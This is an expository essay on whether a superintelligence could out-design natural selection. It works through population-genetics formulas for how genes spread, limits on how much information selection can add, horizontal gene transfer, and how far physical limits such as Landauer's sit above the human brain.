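# Can a Superintelligence Out-Design Evolution, and How Far Above the Human Brain Are the Physical Limits of Computation?

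## What evolution shows is possible and what physics forbids

A superintelligence is a hypothetical reasoning system that designs better than the best humans in practically every field. Writers on artificial intelligence ask whether such a system could match, and then surpass, what natural selection has produced, above all the human brain. They also ask how much more computing than the brain does the laws of physics would allow with the same mass or the same supply of energy.

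Many who expect superintelligence to be powerful argue that evolution is easy to beat and that the physical limits are remote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to lead to human extinction unless governments intervene. Its statement *The Problem* argues that AI will not stall at the human level, because humans are a young species and evolution has barely begun to explore the range of possible minds. It adds that evolution has worked under constraints unrelated to thinking. The human birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, which limited brain size, whereas a company that wants ten times the hardware can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

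This reasoning conflates a claim from biology, a claim from physics and a conclusion about thinking. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Selection as an optimizer

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the conditions for natural selection to three, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Selection*: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. In Darwin's example, wolves with especially long legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more pups, which inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads through the population over many generations. Biologists measure the advantage as fitness, an organism's expected number of offspring relative to others in its population. If carriers of a gene variant have on average 103 offspring for every 100 that non-carriers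 have, their relative fitness is 1.03, an advantage of 3%.

An optimizer is any process that searches among possible designs and keeps those that score better on some measure. Natural selection does this without a mind, with mutation supplying the candidates and the number of offspring serving as the score. In his 2007 essay *An Alien God*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this process statistically: mutation is random, but genes correlate with how often their carriers reproduce, and over millions of years the correlation adds up to something powerful. The process has no foresight. A mutation spreads if it helps its current carriers reproduce, regardless of what it might make possible ten mutations later.

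The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx shows the consequence. It runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the aorta near the heart and climbs back up to the larynx, so it takes about fifteen feet of nerve to cover a short distance. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, traces the detour to fish, in which the same nerve took a straight path to the gills. As necks lengthened, so did the loop. Rerouting the nerve would take a handful of simultaneous genetic changes, each useless without the rest. An engineer could make them all at once, but selection can't produce them one helpful step at a time.

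Evolution didn't select for intelligence itself, either. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that intelligence uses energy and can delay an animal's maturity, and that animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also goes into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. An engineer who selected designs for reasoning alone would have a different, and probably easier, problem than evolution had.

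### Two readings of "lower bound"

Arguments from evolution often treat its products as a "lower bound", and the phrase covers two claims that are worth keeping apart.

One argument is about what can exist. Whatever evolution has built is physically possible, so the best that physics allows must be at least that good. The physicist Richard Feynman reasoned this way in a 1959 lecture on miniaturization, which the If Anyone Builds It page retells. Feynman wanted to know how small a library could be. He put all the books in the world at about 10^15 bits, where a bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, such as the outcomes of a fair coin toss. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit, he arrived at a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, a barely visible speck of dust. DNA already stores information at about 50 atoms per bit, which shows that matter can hold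 information this densely even if nobody knows how to make the cube. A two-terabyte memory card is far less dense, holding about a fifty-seventh as much in a storage element several times as wide.

The other claim is that a process that searches better than evolution could produce designs in less time. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky contrasts selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and then posts the code for others to use. A new venom that evolves in snakes, by contrast, does nothing for foxes. The term "lower bound" fits the existence claim better than this one, because the time evolution took doesn't guarantee that a particular rival will be faster.

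Neither claim establishes how much better than evolution a designer could do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that large language models learn 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) less efficiently than humans, measured by the computation a brain performs by adulthood. If that is right, and leaving aside whatever the genome supplies at birth, the brain shows that AI could learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than it did in 2025, but not that anything could learn more efficiently than a brain. The paper also judges that the limit is probably far above human efficiency, but that judgment needs other evidence.

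Evidence that a biological design can be improved on has to come from a calculation or from a better design that someone has built. In 1998 Robert Freitas, who writes on medical nanotechnology, did such a calculation for red blood cells. He designed an artificial cell one micron across that would store oxygen under pressure in a shell of diamond or corundum. Assuming a pressure of 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of what the shell should withstand, he found that the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissue per unit volume as a natural one. This result depends on the strength of the shell, not on how slowly evolution works. Nobody has built the cell, and the If Anyone Builds It page grants that Freitas's exact design might not work.

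Physics also sets upper bounds on performance. No system can exceed these bounds if the known laws of physics hold, but it may not be possible to reach them either.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for a designer far beyond evolution then has four steps:

1. Natural selection produced human cognition.
2. Natural selection is a poor searcher: it is slow, it has no foresight, and it cannot copy a good design from one lineage to another.
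3. So a better searcher could match what selection produced, and pass it.
4. Physics permits far more computation than brains perform.

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers made earlier arguments from evolution, but these cover only human-level machines.

The fourth step needs a way to measure computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2, and FLOP/s is the number of these a computer does per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with an extremely simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. The second figure is roughly a thousand times the first, so any estimate of how much brains compute depends on how much of a neuron's detail matters to thinking.

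Energy gives a second measure. Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit. It equals Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times ln 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. *Information and thermodynamics* (2015) explains that the limit applies to operations whose output doesn't determine their input. Resetting a bit to zero is one example, because the bit ends up as 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Clearing a gigabyte, which is eight billion bits, must therefore release at least 2.4 × 10^-11 joules. In practice erasure releases much more heat, according to a review by Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, orders of magnitude less than AI systems need. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) places Landauer-scale efficiency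 far beyond current hardware.

Each step can fail. Few people in this debate doubt that selection produced the brain, but full cognition includes what people know, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) stresses that human knowledge took millennia of observation and testing by billions of individuals. Matching the brain would therefore reproduce people's ability to learn, but not what they have learned. This matters less for AI systems that start by training on the written record, except for knowledge the record leaves out.

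Even a poor search may have found the best designs, given hundreds of millions of years. *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, a question on a web forum, quotes the strongest version of this view, Jacob Cannell's claim that cells operate close to Landauer's limit, eyes detect single photons, and the brain is near several physical limits at once. Cannell also disputes a favorite example of poor design, the vertebrate eye, in which the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, causing a blind spot. Yudkowsky treats this as a blunder, and octopus eyes avoid it, but Cannell replies that on the modern view the vertebrate arrangement is, if anything, the better one. Because the eye is disputed, the giraffe's nerve is a safer example of poor design.

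Cannell's point about photons holds for sensitivity, since no designer can make an eye that responds to less than one photon. But an eye at that limit still cannot see infrared light or read a newspaper from a mile away, so a trait can be at the physical limit on one measure and have room to improve on others. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that brains, too, would soon run into physical limits if they had more neurons or faster signals between them, because neurons communicate through noisy chemistry. Those limits apply to brains made of neurons. A machine can use other parts, and it need not fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts.

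The third step assumes that evolution is slow because of its own limitations, not because the problem is hard, but some problems are slow to solve by any method. Biologists picture the possible genomes as a landscape, in which neighboring points differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) analyzes a standard family of landscapes in which the effect of each gene depends on K others. Even with K as low as 2, finding a local peak, a point from which no single mutation helps, is among the hardest problems in a class that computer scientists generally believe has no efficient general solution. If they are right, no kind of evolution and no superintelligence can quickly find a peak on every landscape in the family.

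But this result concerns the worst cases, and a designer can beat evolution without reaching a peak. If selection often fails to reach one, organisms still have room for improvement, which supports the argument that a designer could do better. The same paper constructs landscapes with a single peak where selection needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of n, the number of genes, even though a path of fewer than n steps leads to the peak from every starting point. A searcher that could recognize the short path would get there far sooner, but nobody knows which kind of landscape intelligence has.

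Intelligence could be very hard to find even though blind selection found it, as Shulman and Bostrom show. Suppose that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Every civilization that evolves will still find that intelligence arose on its own planet. If evolution on Earth was that lucky, brains would be just as possible, but we would have less reason to expect a better searcher to find them.

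Upper bounds from physics apply to hardware, but ability has other limits too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best intelligence its computation could support, and that even a perfect reasoner would not know everything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that extra computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving, but brings diminishing returns in real-world domains, where part of the outcome is unpredictable however much computation is available.

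It is an open question how much of science and engineering is like the die and how much is like the theorem. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the range of possibilities in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. If each equal gain in ability takes another tenfold increase in computing, ten orders of magnitude of room allow ten such gains. If ability grows in proportion to computing, the same room allows a ten-billion-fold increase, though it is unclear what being ten billion times as able would mean. They think no definitive answer is possible.

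### Nine cases

Five cases from biology test the claims about search. The spread of a single useful gene shows how slow selection is and what copying between designs would change. The amount of information selection can add to a genome per generation limits how much design evolution can have done. The computing needed to rerun the evolution of intelligence shows whether engineers could simply repeat the search. Photosynthesis tests whether people can improve a process much older than humans. Enzymes allow a direct comparison of evolved and designed proteins.

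Four cases concern how far computing could improve on the brain. The first compares Landauer's limit with AI chips and reversible computing to show how much less energy an operation could take. The second uses the brain to test Cannell's claim that evolution has already come close to the physical limits. The third gives the upper bound that quantum mechanics and gravity set on the speed of a one-kilogram computer. The fourth estimates the total room for improvement and examines whether orders of magnitude more computation would lead to better thinking.

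## How a useful gene spreads, and what copying between designs changes

A gene variant spreads through a population only by descent. An animal born without it can't pick it up from a neighbor, however useful it is, so the variant becomes common only as fast as its carriers out-reproduce the others. Biologists can calculate how long that takes. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky used two of their standard formulas to argue that natural selection is a weak designer, and compared it with a human programmer.

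Both formulas depend on the selection coefficient, s, which is a variant's proportional advantage in fitness, so a 3% advantage means s = 0.03. If N is the size of the population, and fixation is the point at which every member carries the variant, then approximately:

- generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s
- probability of fixation = 2s

A variant with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 therefore has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 768 generations if it does. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, Yudkowsky's figure for humans in hunter-gatherer times, the chance is 2% and the spread takes about 2,763 generations, or 69,000 years if a human generation lasts 25 years. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes would go through 768 generations in eleven days.

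### Why spreading takes so long

*The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) shows that the time formula follows from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. Each generation multiplies this ratio by 1 + s. A new mutation starts with one carrier and N − 1 non-carriers, a ratio of 1/(N − 1). When only one non-carrier remains, the ratio is N − 1. It has grown by a factor of (N − 1)², or roughly N², which takes ln(N²) / ln(1 + s) generations. For small s, ln(1 + s) is close to s, so the time is about 2 ln(N) / s generations.

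The formula has a factor of 2 because the variant takes ln(N) / s generations to spread from one carrier to half the population, and as long again to replace the other half. Most of this time passes while one type or the other is rare. A variant with a 3% advantage that starts with one carrier in a population of 100,000 has only about 370 carriers after 200 generations. Population size has little effect because the time depends on its logarithm. Five times as many individuals would add only 107 generations to the 768, whereas halving the advantage would double the time.

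For small s, a more accurate estimate is 2 ln(sN) / s, from *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), which gives about 530 generations for Yudkowsky's first example. The time is shorter because mutations that survive their first few generations mostly had a lucky start, so they multiply faster than average while they are rare, and because chance eliminates the last non-carriers early. The model behind this estimate replaces individuals one at a time, so its generations don't correspond exactly to Yudkowsky's. Even so, his figure of 768 is probably too high, though it is of the right order of magnitude.

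Whether this is slow depends on the comparison. Naturalists in the early twentieth century worried that selection might spread useful variants too slowly to matter. Calculations like these helped reassure them, according to *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, because evolution has had so much time. Yudkowsky compares evolution with engineers, who have much less time.

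### Why most useful mutations disappear

The formula for the chance of success goes back to R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, describes how Fisher treated a new mutation as a family line that might die out. Carriers have 1 + s surviving offspring on average, but the number varies randomly, and some have none. Even with a 10% advantage, which is very large, the mutation has a one in three chance of vanishing in its first generation.

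In 1927 Haldane calculated the chance that such a line never dies out. A line dies out only if the lines founded by all of the first carrier's offspring die out too. If π is the probability of survival, s is the mutation's advantage, and offspring numbers follow the usual distribution for rare independent events (the Poisson distribution), this condition becomes 1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π). When s and π are small, this gives sπ ≈ π²/2, so π ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 10% advantage therefore dies out about 80% of the time, a result that Charlesworth says often surprises students.

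Population size doesn't appear in the formula because a useful mutation is most likely to be lost while few individuals carry it. Chance stops dominating at roughly 1/(2s) carriers, or about 17 for a 3% advantage, whether the population numbers ten thousand or ten million. The formula assumes that the population stays the same size and that carriers differ only moderately in how many offspring they leave. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version that divides 2s by the variance in offspring number. In a species where a few individuals produce most of the young, useful mutations are therefore even more likely to be lost.

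A mutation that disappears can arise again, but the wait may be long. Yudkowsky assumes a population of a million and an error rate of one in 10^8 per DNA letter per generation, so a particular change arises about once every hundred generations. With a 6% chance of lasting each time, the first success comes after about 1,700 generations on average, which is longer than the roughly 920 generations the mutation would then take to spread.

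### Adaptations with several parts

Complex organs need many genes that work together, and this slows selection further. Suppose gene A is useful by itself, while gene B gives a 5% advantage to animals that have A and does nothing for the rest. When 1% of the population carries A, B helps only one in a hundred of its own carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, B's chance rises to 10%. So B usually spreads only after A has become common, and a third gene that depends on B spreads only after B has. Yudkowsky concludes that, at about a thousand generations per gene, a new complex adaptation takes several million years.

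Readers of the essay pointed out that the stages can overlap. According to a reply in the comments on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, B would indeed come under significant selection once half the population had A. The reply doesn't estimate how long that would take, but by the derivation above, a variant reaches half the population about halfway through its spread. If each gene starts to spread when the one before it is at 50%, a chain of ten takes about 5,500 generations instead of 10,000, which is still the same order of magnitude.

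Evolution runs millions of experiments at once, as another reader objected, but this helps less than it might seem to in organisms that reproduce without sex. If two useful mutations arise in different bacteria, their descendants compete, and one mutation usually drives out the other. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* simulates this with typical advantages of about 2% and one useful mutation per million births. In a population of 10,000, mutations spread one after another, but from about 100,000 upward they overlap and compete. Under several of the approximations that the paper reviews, the speed of adaptation in very large populations grows only with the logarithm of population size, so going from a million individuals to a trillion would roughly double it.

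Sex removes much of this waste. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, a process called recombination, so two useful mutations from different ancestors can end up on the same chromosome. Stephan and Laurent (2026), in *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes*, calculated how long such a pair takes to reach fixation when the two genes lie close together. The chromosome with both mutations has to displace the one with only the stronger mutation, and its only advantage over that chromosome is the weaker mutation. The pair therefore spreads at about the pace the formula gives for the weaker mutation alone, a little faster if recombination is frequent and more slowly if it is rare.

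### Many variants at once

Recent evidence from human DNA shows that selection can act on many parts of the genome at once. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. The researchers looked for variants that became steadily more or less common, by more than migration and mixing between populations could explain. At 479 places in the genome they put the probability of selection above 99%, and they think the true number of places is in the thousands. The median selection coefficient was 0.86%.

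By Yudkowsky's formula, a new variant with that advantage would take about 3,200 generations to spread through a population of a million. The selection that Akbari and colleagues describe took place mostly within the last 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. Very few variants could have gone from a single carrier to everyone in that time, so selection changed this population through partial shifts in the frequencies of hundreds of variants. Together these shifts were large enough to move the genetic scores that predict some complex traits today, including body fat, by about one standard deviation, although nobody knows how the scores relate to the traits that mattered in the past.

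Selection also often works on variants that are already common, which helps them spread. A variant at 10% when conditions begin to favor it is unlikely to be lost by chance. With an advantage of 0.86%, it needs about 510 generations to reach 90%, because its ratio to the alternative only has to grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1.

However, the formula assumes a constant advantage, which is often false over thousands of generations. One variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to a frequency of about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become common. An engineer's useful part can also become obsolete, but usually not while it is still being distributed.

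These findings weaken the case for judging the speed of evolution as a whole by how fast one gene spreads. A species can improve in hundreds of respects in the time one new gene would take to reach fixation, though selection can add only a limited amount of information to a genome per generation. A small improvement in a trait can also bring a large reproductive advantage. If a gene makes an animal 1% faster and the animal then wins most of its races, s may be far above 0.01. However, none of this lets one species use what another has evolved, and Yudkowsky's argument about copying is based on that limitation.

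### What an engineer can copy

Foxes can't acquire a gene for a new snake venom because foxes and snakes don't interbreed. Even within a species, a useful gene spreads only through the extra offspring its carriers have. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky compares this to Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 cars, and repeat this until he has a million. In a market, investors would notice the profits and lend Ford money, and competitors would build similar cars.

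A human designer can take a part from anywhere, change several parts together, and add one now because another will need it later. Once Yudkowsky's programmer has posted the code from that one afternoon, anyone can copy it, and neither formula for selection applies. A 3% improvement that an engineer has recognized doesn't have a 94% chance of being lost by accident. If every computer that has a file passes it to one new computer per round, a million computers have it after 20 rounds, compared with 2,763 generations for the gene.

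Counting only the programmer's afternoon leaves out most of the time and effort involved. The programmer also relies on a brain that selection produced, years of education, and languages and libraries that other people wrote. In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that most tools become effective only through thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users accumulates (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). If so, the comparison with a single programmer is misleading, but the argument about copying is stronger, because such a community depends on people being able to use one another's work.

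Human culture has copied designs for a very long time, so ordinary engineers already have the advantage over evolution that Yudkowsky describes. That advantage doesn't by itself show that a superintelligence would be far better than they are. AI adds the ability to copy the designer. A human expert's skill takes decades to build and is lost when the expert dies, and students have to learn it from the beginning. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run another copy with all the same abilities.

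Carl Shulman described the consequences in the same 2008 exchange, for a hypothetical technology that would run copies of human brains as software. Once one copy had learned a new programming language, teaching the others would be wasteful, because the owner could duplicate the one that knew it. Even small differences in productivity would decide which version people copied, and the better one would soon replace the rest. His reasoning depends only on the skill being stored in the file, so it also applies to AI models.

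Copying one ability into a different model is much harder. A skill depends on numbers throughout a neural network, so an engineer can't cut it out as a separate part. Developers can train one model on another's output, but then the second model has to learn the skill. Yudkowsky argued similarly in his debate with Hanson that a human could not plug in the improved brain algorithms that AIs might trade among themselves. Hanson thought innovations would keep leaking between AIs, as they do between human groups, unless something stopped them. They disagreed about whether one AI could get far ahead of its rivals. On either view, AIs that can share parts would improve faster than species that can't share them.

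### Genes that cross between species

Evolution does sometimes copy genes between lineages, and bacteria do it constantly. Many carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass from one cell to another, even between species. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer because the gene moves sideways rather than from parent to offspring. In *Gene sharing among plasmids and chromosomes* (2022), Wang, Batra and colleagues studied 2,635 bacterial samples from a family that includes *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Of the 416 antibiotic resistance genes they found, a third occurred both on plasmids and on main chromosomes, and the family trees of those genes indicated that they had moved between lineages.

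A gene can improve in one species and then benefit another. *Evolutionary “Crowdsourcing”* reports that a set of mutations in one resistance gene had largely the same measured effects in three species of gut bacteria. In simulations, a version of the gene that had adapted in one species was also well adapted in the others. Yudkowsky's claim that evolutions don't imitate one another is therefore wrong for bacteria.

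For animals it is nearly right, and venom is a good test. Animals have evolved venom independently more than a hundred times, according to Undheim and Jenner (2021), *Phylogenetic analyses suggest centipede venom arsenals were repeatedly stocked*. An engineer who needed a hundred venoms would have based the rest on the first. But when Undheim and Jenner compared centipede venom genes with genes from other organisms, they found five families whose nearest relatives belong to bacteria and fungi, and which had arrived through at least eight separate transfers. To rule out contamination, they looked for the genes in the only published centipede genome and found most of them there, with the interruptions typical of animal genes. Some caterpillars have acquired toxin genes from bacteria in the same way, according to *Divergent venom effectors correlate with ecological niche in neuropteran predators*.

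Centipede fossils go back 418 million years, so eight known transfers come to about one every fifty million years. More may turn up, since biologists have studied few venomous species closely. Even at ten times that rate, an animal lineage would acquire a venom gene by transfer about once every five million years.

### What a copied part needs

A part that works in one body may not work in another. One of the centipede proteins seems to come from a bacterial toxin that kills insects by making holes in their cells. The centipede version kept the hole-making section but lacks the sections that bind the bacterial toxins to their targets, so selection apparently had to modify the gene after it arrived. In bacteria, Wang and colleagues found that resistance genes present in nearly all of a species' chromosomes turned up on plasmids less often than genes that only a few strains carry. One possible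 reason is that a gene shared by the whole species interacts more with the rest of the cell.

Transferred genes can also harm their new hosts. In *Horizontal Gene Transfer, Fitness Costs and Mobility*, Sezmis, Woods and colleagues (2023) grew a harmless bacterium with DNA from two drug-resistant strains of a related species. The DNA transferred even without strong selection for it, but the harm it did to its new hosts affected how far each gene spread.

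Engineers face the same problem when code depends on a library that the new system lacks, or a part doesn't fit its new machine. But an engineer who understands why a part works can often predict what else has to change and make those changes before installing it, while selection can only try the part as it is. This understanding matters more as designs become more complicated, and a more capable designer would have an advantage over human engineers, who also struggle to move parts between systems they don't fully understand. When people deliberately move genes between species, for instance to improve crops, much of the work goes into making the gene function in its new host. Duplicating an AI model exactly avoids the problem of fit, but it copies every flaw along with every skill.

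Biology remains well ahead of engineering at self-replication. Yudkowsky conceded in 2007 that engineers could not build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. One reader suggested that a machine shop with a smelter and blueprints could make all its own parts, but such a shop would fill a building and need people to run it. A butterfly makes more butterflies from leaves and nectar, and each egg contains both the instructions and the machinery to carry them out. Copying an AI model duplicates only the instructions. Each additional copy that runs at the same time needs its own share of computing hardware, which is made in chip factories that are among the largest and most expensive things people build.

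## How much information selection can add in a generation

A species can improve in many respects at once, so the time one gene takes to spread isn't enough to determine how fast evolution works. Another measure is how much information selection can add to a species' whole stock of genes in one generation. In a second 2007 essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that the limit for a mammal species is about 1 bit. He also argued that all the DNA that matters in a human must fit into 25 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs from a phone. That would be little design for 3.85 billion years of evolution, and he gave it as a reason to doubt that evolution's accumulated work is beyond human intelligence.

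### The 25-megabyte argument

Suppose two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size. On average, two of the 16 live to reproduce, or one in eight. Picking one possibility out of eight takes 3 bits, so Yudkowsky counted this as 3 bits of selection. If the parents have four children and two survive, that is 1 bit. Many mammals have more than four young, but chance causes many of the deaths, so he took 1 bit per generation as a rough limit for mammals. That limit is the total for all the gene variants under selection in the species.

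Most of this selection only repairs damage. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 10^8 per generation, and far more of these errors do harm than good. Biologists summarize what it takes to remove the harmful ones as "one mutation, one death". In a stable population every harmful mutation must eventually disappear, which happens when its carriers die or fail to reproduce. A mutation that kills embryos disappears at once, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Each takes one death to remove, so an unimportant gene needs as much selection to keep it intact as a vital one.

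From these premises Yudkowsky concluded that if selection supplies 1 bit per generation and one letter in 10^8 mutates, selection can maintain about 10^8 letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so 10^8 letters hold 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, so on this argument about 97% of it must be junk. Animals would have reached the limit within a hundred million generations of the first multicellular life, and since then they could have gained new complexity only by losing some of what they had.

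### Why the simulation disagreed

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the result. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, who inherited a random mixture of the parents' genes, and the better half of all the children survived. With a 10% chance of error per gene, selection should have kept about ten genes intact, but it kept about twenty. Wei Dai, a computer engineer commenting on the essay, rewrote the program to run faster and tried it on 1,000 individuals with 1,000 genes each. The number of genes that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate quadrupled the number. At an error rate of 0.5%, the simulated population kept about 947 genes intact, compared with the roughly 200 that the argument predicts.

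Each death can remove many harmful mutations at once, because the animals carrying the largest number of them are the likeliest to die. Yudkowsky had mistakenly assumed that if each mutation leads to one death, each death removes only one mutation. In a later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he explains the inverse square. If the average animal carries n harmful mutations, individuals typically differ from that average by about the square root of n. With an average of 10,000 mutations, the typical difference is 100, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 80. Selection can therefore cancel about 80 new mutations per animal in each generation.

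The inverse square of the mammalian error rate is 10^16 letters, more than three million times the length of the human genome, so the limit no longer excludes anything. The simulation makes selection more effective than it is in nature, where no environment removes exactly the worse half of a population. But it still shows that the 25-megabyte limit doesn't follow from the premises.

Yudkowsky put a warning on the essay and withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, which he had added to older work. He still believed that species gain roughly one bit per generation, because nobody sees them gaining thousands and a dog seems no more complex than a dinosaur. Wei Dai replied that useful mutations may simply be rare. The human genome may still hold no more than 25 megabytes of useful information, but the calculation doesn't establish that limit.

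### The cost of selection

The idea that selection can do only a limited amount in each generation is much older than the essay. In 1957, Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for a useful mutation to spread. In an asexual species where a share p of the population has a useful variant with advantage s, selection removes about s(1 − p) of the population each generation and raises p by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p, the share of the population that dies per unit increase in p. Because s cancels, weak selection takes longer than strong selection but requires the same number of deaths. Adding up the deaths from a starting share p₀ until everyone has the variant gives −ln(p₀) times the population size, or about 14 times the population size for a variant that starts at one in a million.

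Haldane estimated that, in animals with paired chromosomes, replacing one gene variant with another typically requires selective deaths totaling 30 times the population size. If selection can remove a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. Nunney (2003) recounts that Haldane thought species were unlikely to exceed this rate for long. Haldane assumed that each replacement requires a separate set of deaths, an assumption that later misled Yudkowsky.

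The quantity −ln(p₀) also measures information. The essay *Fruit of Preterition* identifies it as the variant's surprisal, or how improbable the outcome was at the start. A variant that begins at a frequency of one in a million and spreads to everyone has a surprisal of about 20 bits.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had already used this connection to estimate how much information evolution has accumulated. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he showed that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while it replaces old variants with better ones. He took this loss to be 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, the ancestors of today's higher animals have gained about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

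Robert Worden derived the formula that Yudkowsky used. In 1995, he argued that if each couple has n offspring, a species gains at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation, or 3 bits when n is 16. He meant information that shows in the body or behavior. He gives examples in a 2022 postscript to *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes them all blue, the species gains 1 bit. It also gains 1 bit if the spread of its members' weights around the average narrows from 10 kilograms to 5.

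Worden applied the limit to the human brain. Since the same few bits must cover every organ, he expects the brain's share to be less than 1 bit per generation. Two million years is about 80,000 generations of 25 years, so the evolution of human intelligence in that time would have added less than 10 kilobytes to the brain's design. In his view, nearly all of that design was already present in other mammals.

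### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the worse half dies. The population gains at most about 1 bit per generation if parents only clone themselves, but on the order of the square root of G if they mix their genes. With G at 10^8, which Worden takes as the size of the human genome in bits, random genomes typically differ from the mean by 5,000 good positions, and the better half of the population exceeds it by about 4,000 on average.

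Sex has this effect because it restores the variation that selection uses up. A child gets about half its genes from each parent, so children are on average as good as their parents. But some get more of the good variants than others, and selection can again keep the better half. A cloned child differs from its parent only by new mutations, most of which make it worse.

However, gaining 4,000 good positions can take fewer than 4,000 bits of information. Wei Dai illustrated this with a student who has to guess the answers to a true-or-false exam of 100 questions. A friend has seen the answer key but can send only 1 bit. If the friend sends the answer to one question, the student's expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If the friend instead sends whichever of "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and the student gives that answer every time, the expected score rises to about 54. Similarly,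 slight improvements at many positions can add up to a large gain in fitness while carrying little information per position.

Worden objects that MacKay never defined information in a way that relates to an animal's actual traits, and calls it absurd to assume that contributions to fitness add up. A cell that needs a chain of enzymes gains nothing from having all but one of them, so he thinks the contributions should multiply. But multiplication alone doesn't restore his limit, because ranking animals by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the numbers' logarithms, so the same half would survive. His objection is stronger for parts that are useless until other parts are in place. He also points out that selection can't spread a good variant until one arises, whereas MacKay's population starts with a good variant of almost every gene.

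Later simulations support MacKay on the value of mixing genes. In *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, Cohen and Kessler modeled bacteria that pick up genes from their surroundings and found that this greatly sped up adaptation in populations of intermediate size. They too assumed that the effects of genes on fitness add up, so their result doesn't answer Worden's objection.

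### A message bred into flies

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), the computer scientist Chris Watkins defined the information that selection puts into each animal. He imagined a geneticist, Alice, who is in prison and can send messages to her colleague Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She catches wild flies, chooses which ones may breed for many generations, and releases the last generation on an agreed day. Bob catches a single fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The more distinct varieties of fly Alice can reliably produce, the more information she can send. Watkins limits Bob to one fly because each member of a species has to carry the instructions for building that species.

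Mutations corrupt the message in every generation. Without sex, the most Alice can send is proportional to ln(N)/u, where N is the number of flies and u is the error rate per gene. With sex and enough flies, it is proportional to 1/u², as Wei Dai had found. If u is one in a thousand, Alice can send fewer than 700 bits using a genome short enough for selection to keep it perfect. With sex and a very long genome, Watkins' formula gives about 115,000 bits, though he derived it for a simplified kind of sex in which each child draws its genes from the whole population. In simulations with 500 flies and two parents per child, the capacity was somewhat lower but still far above the capacity without sex.

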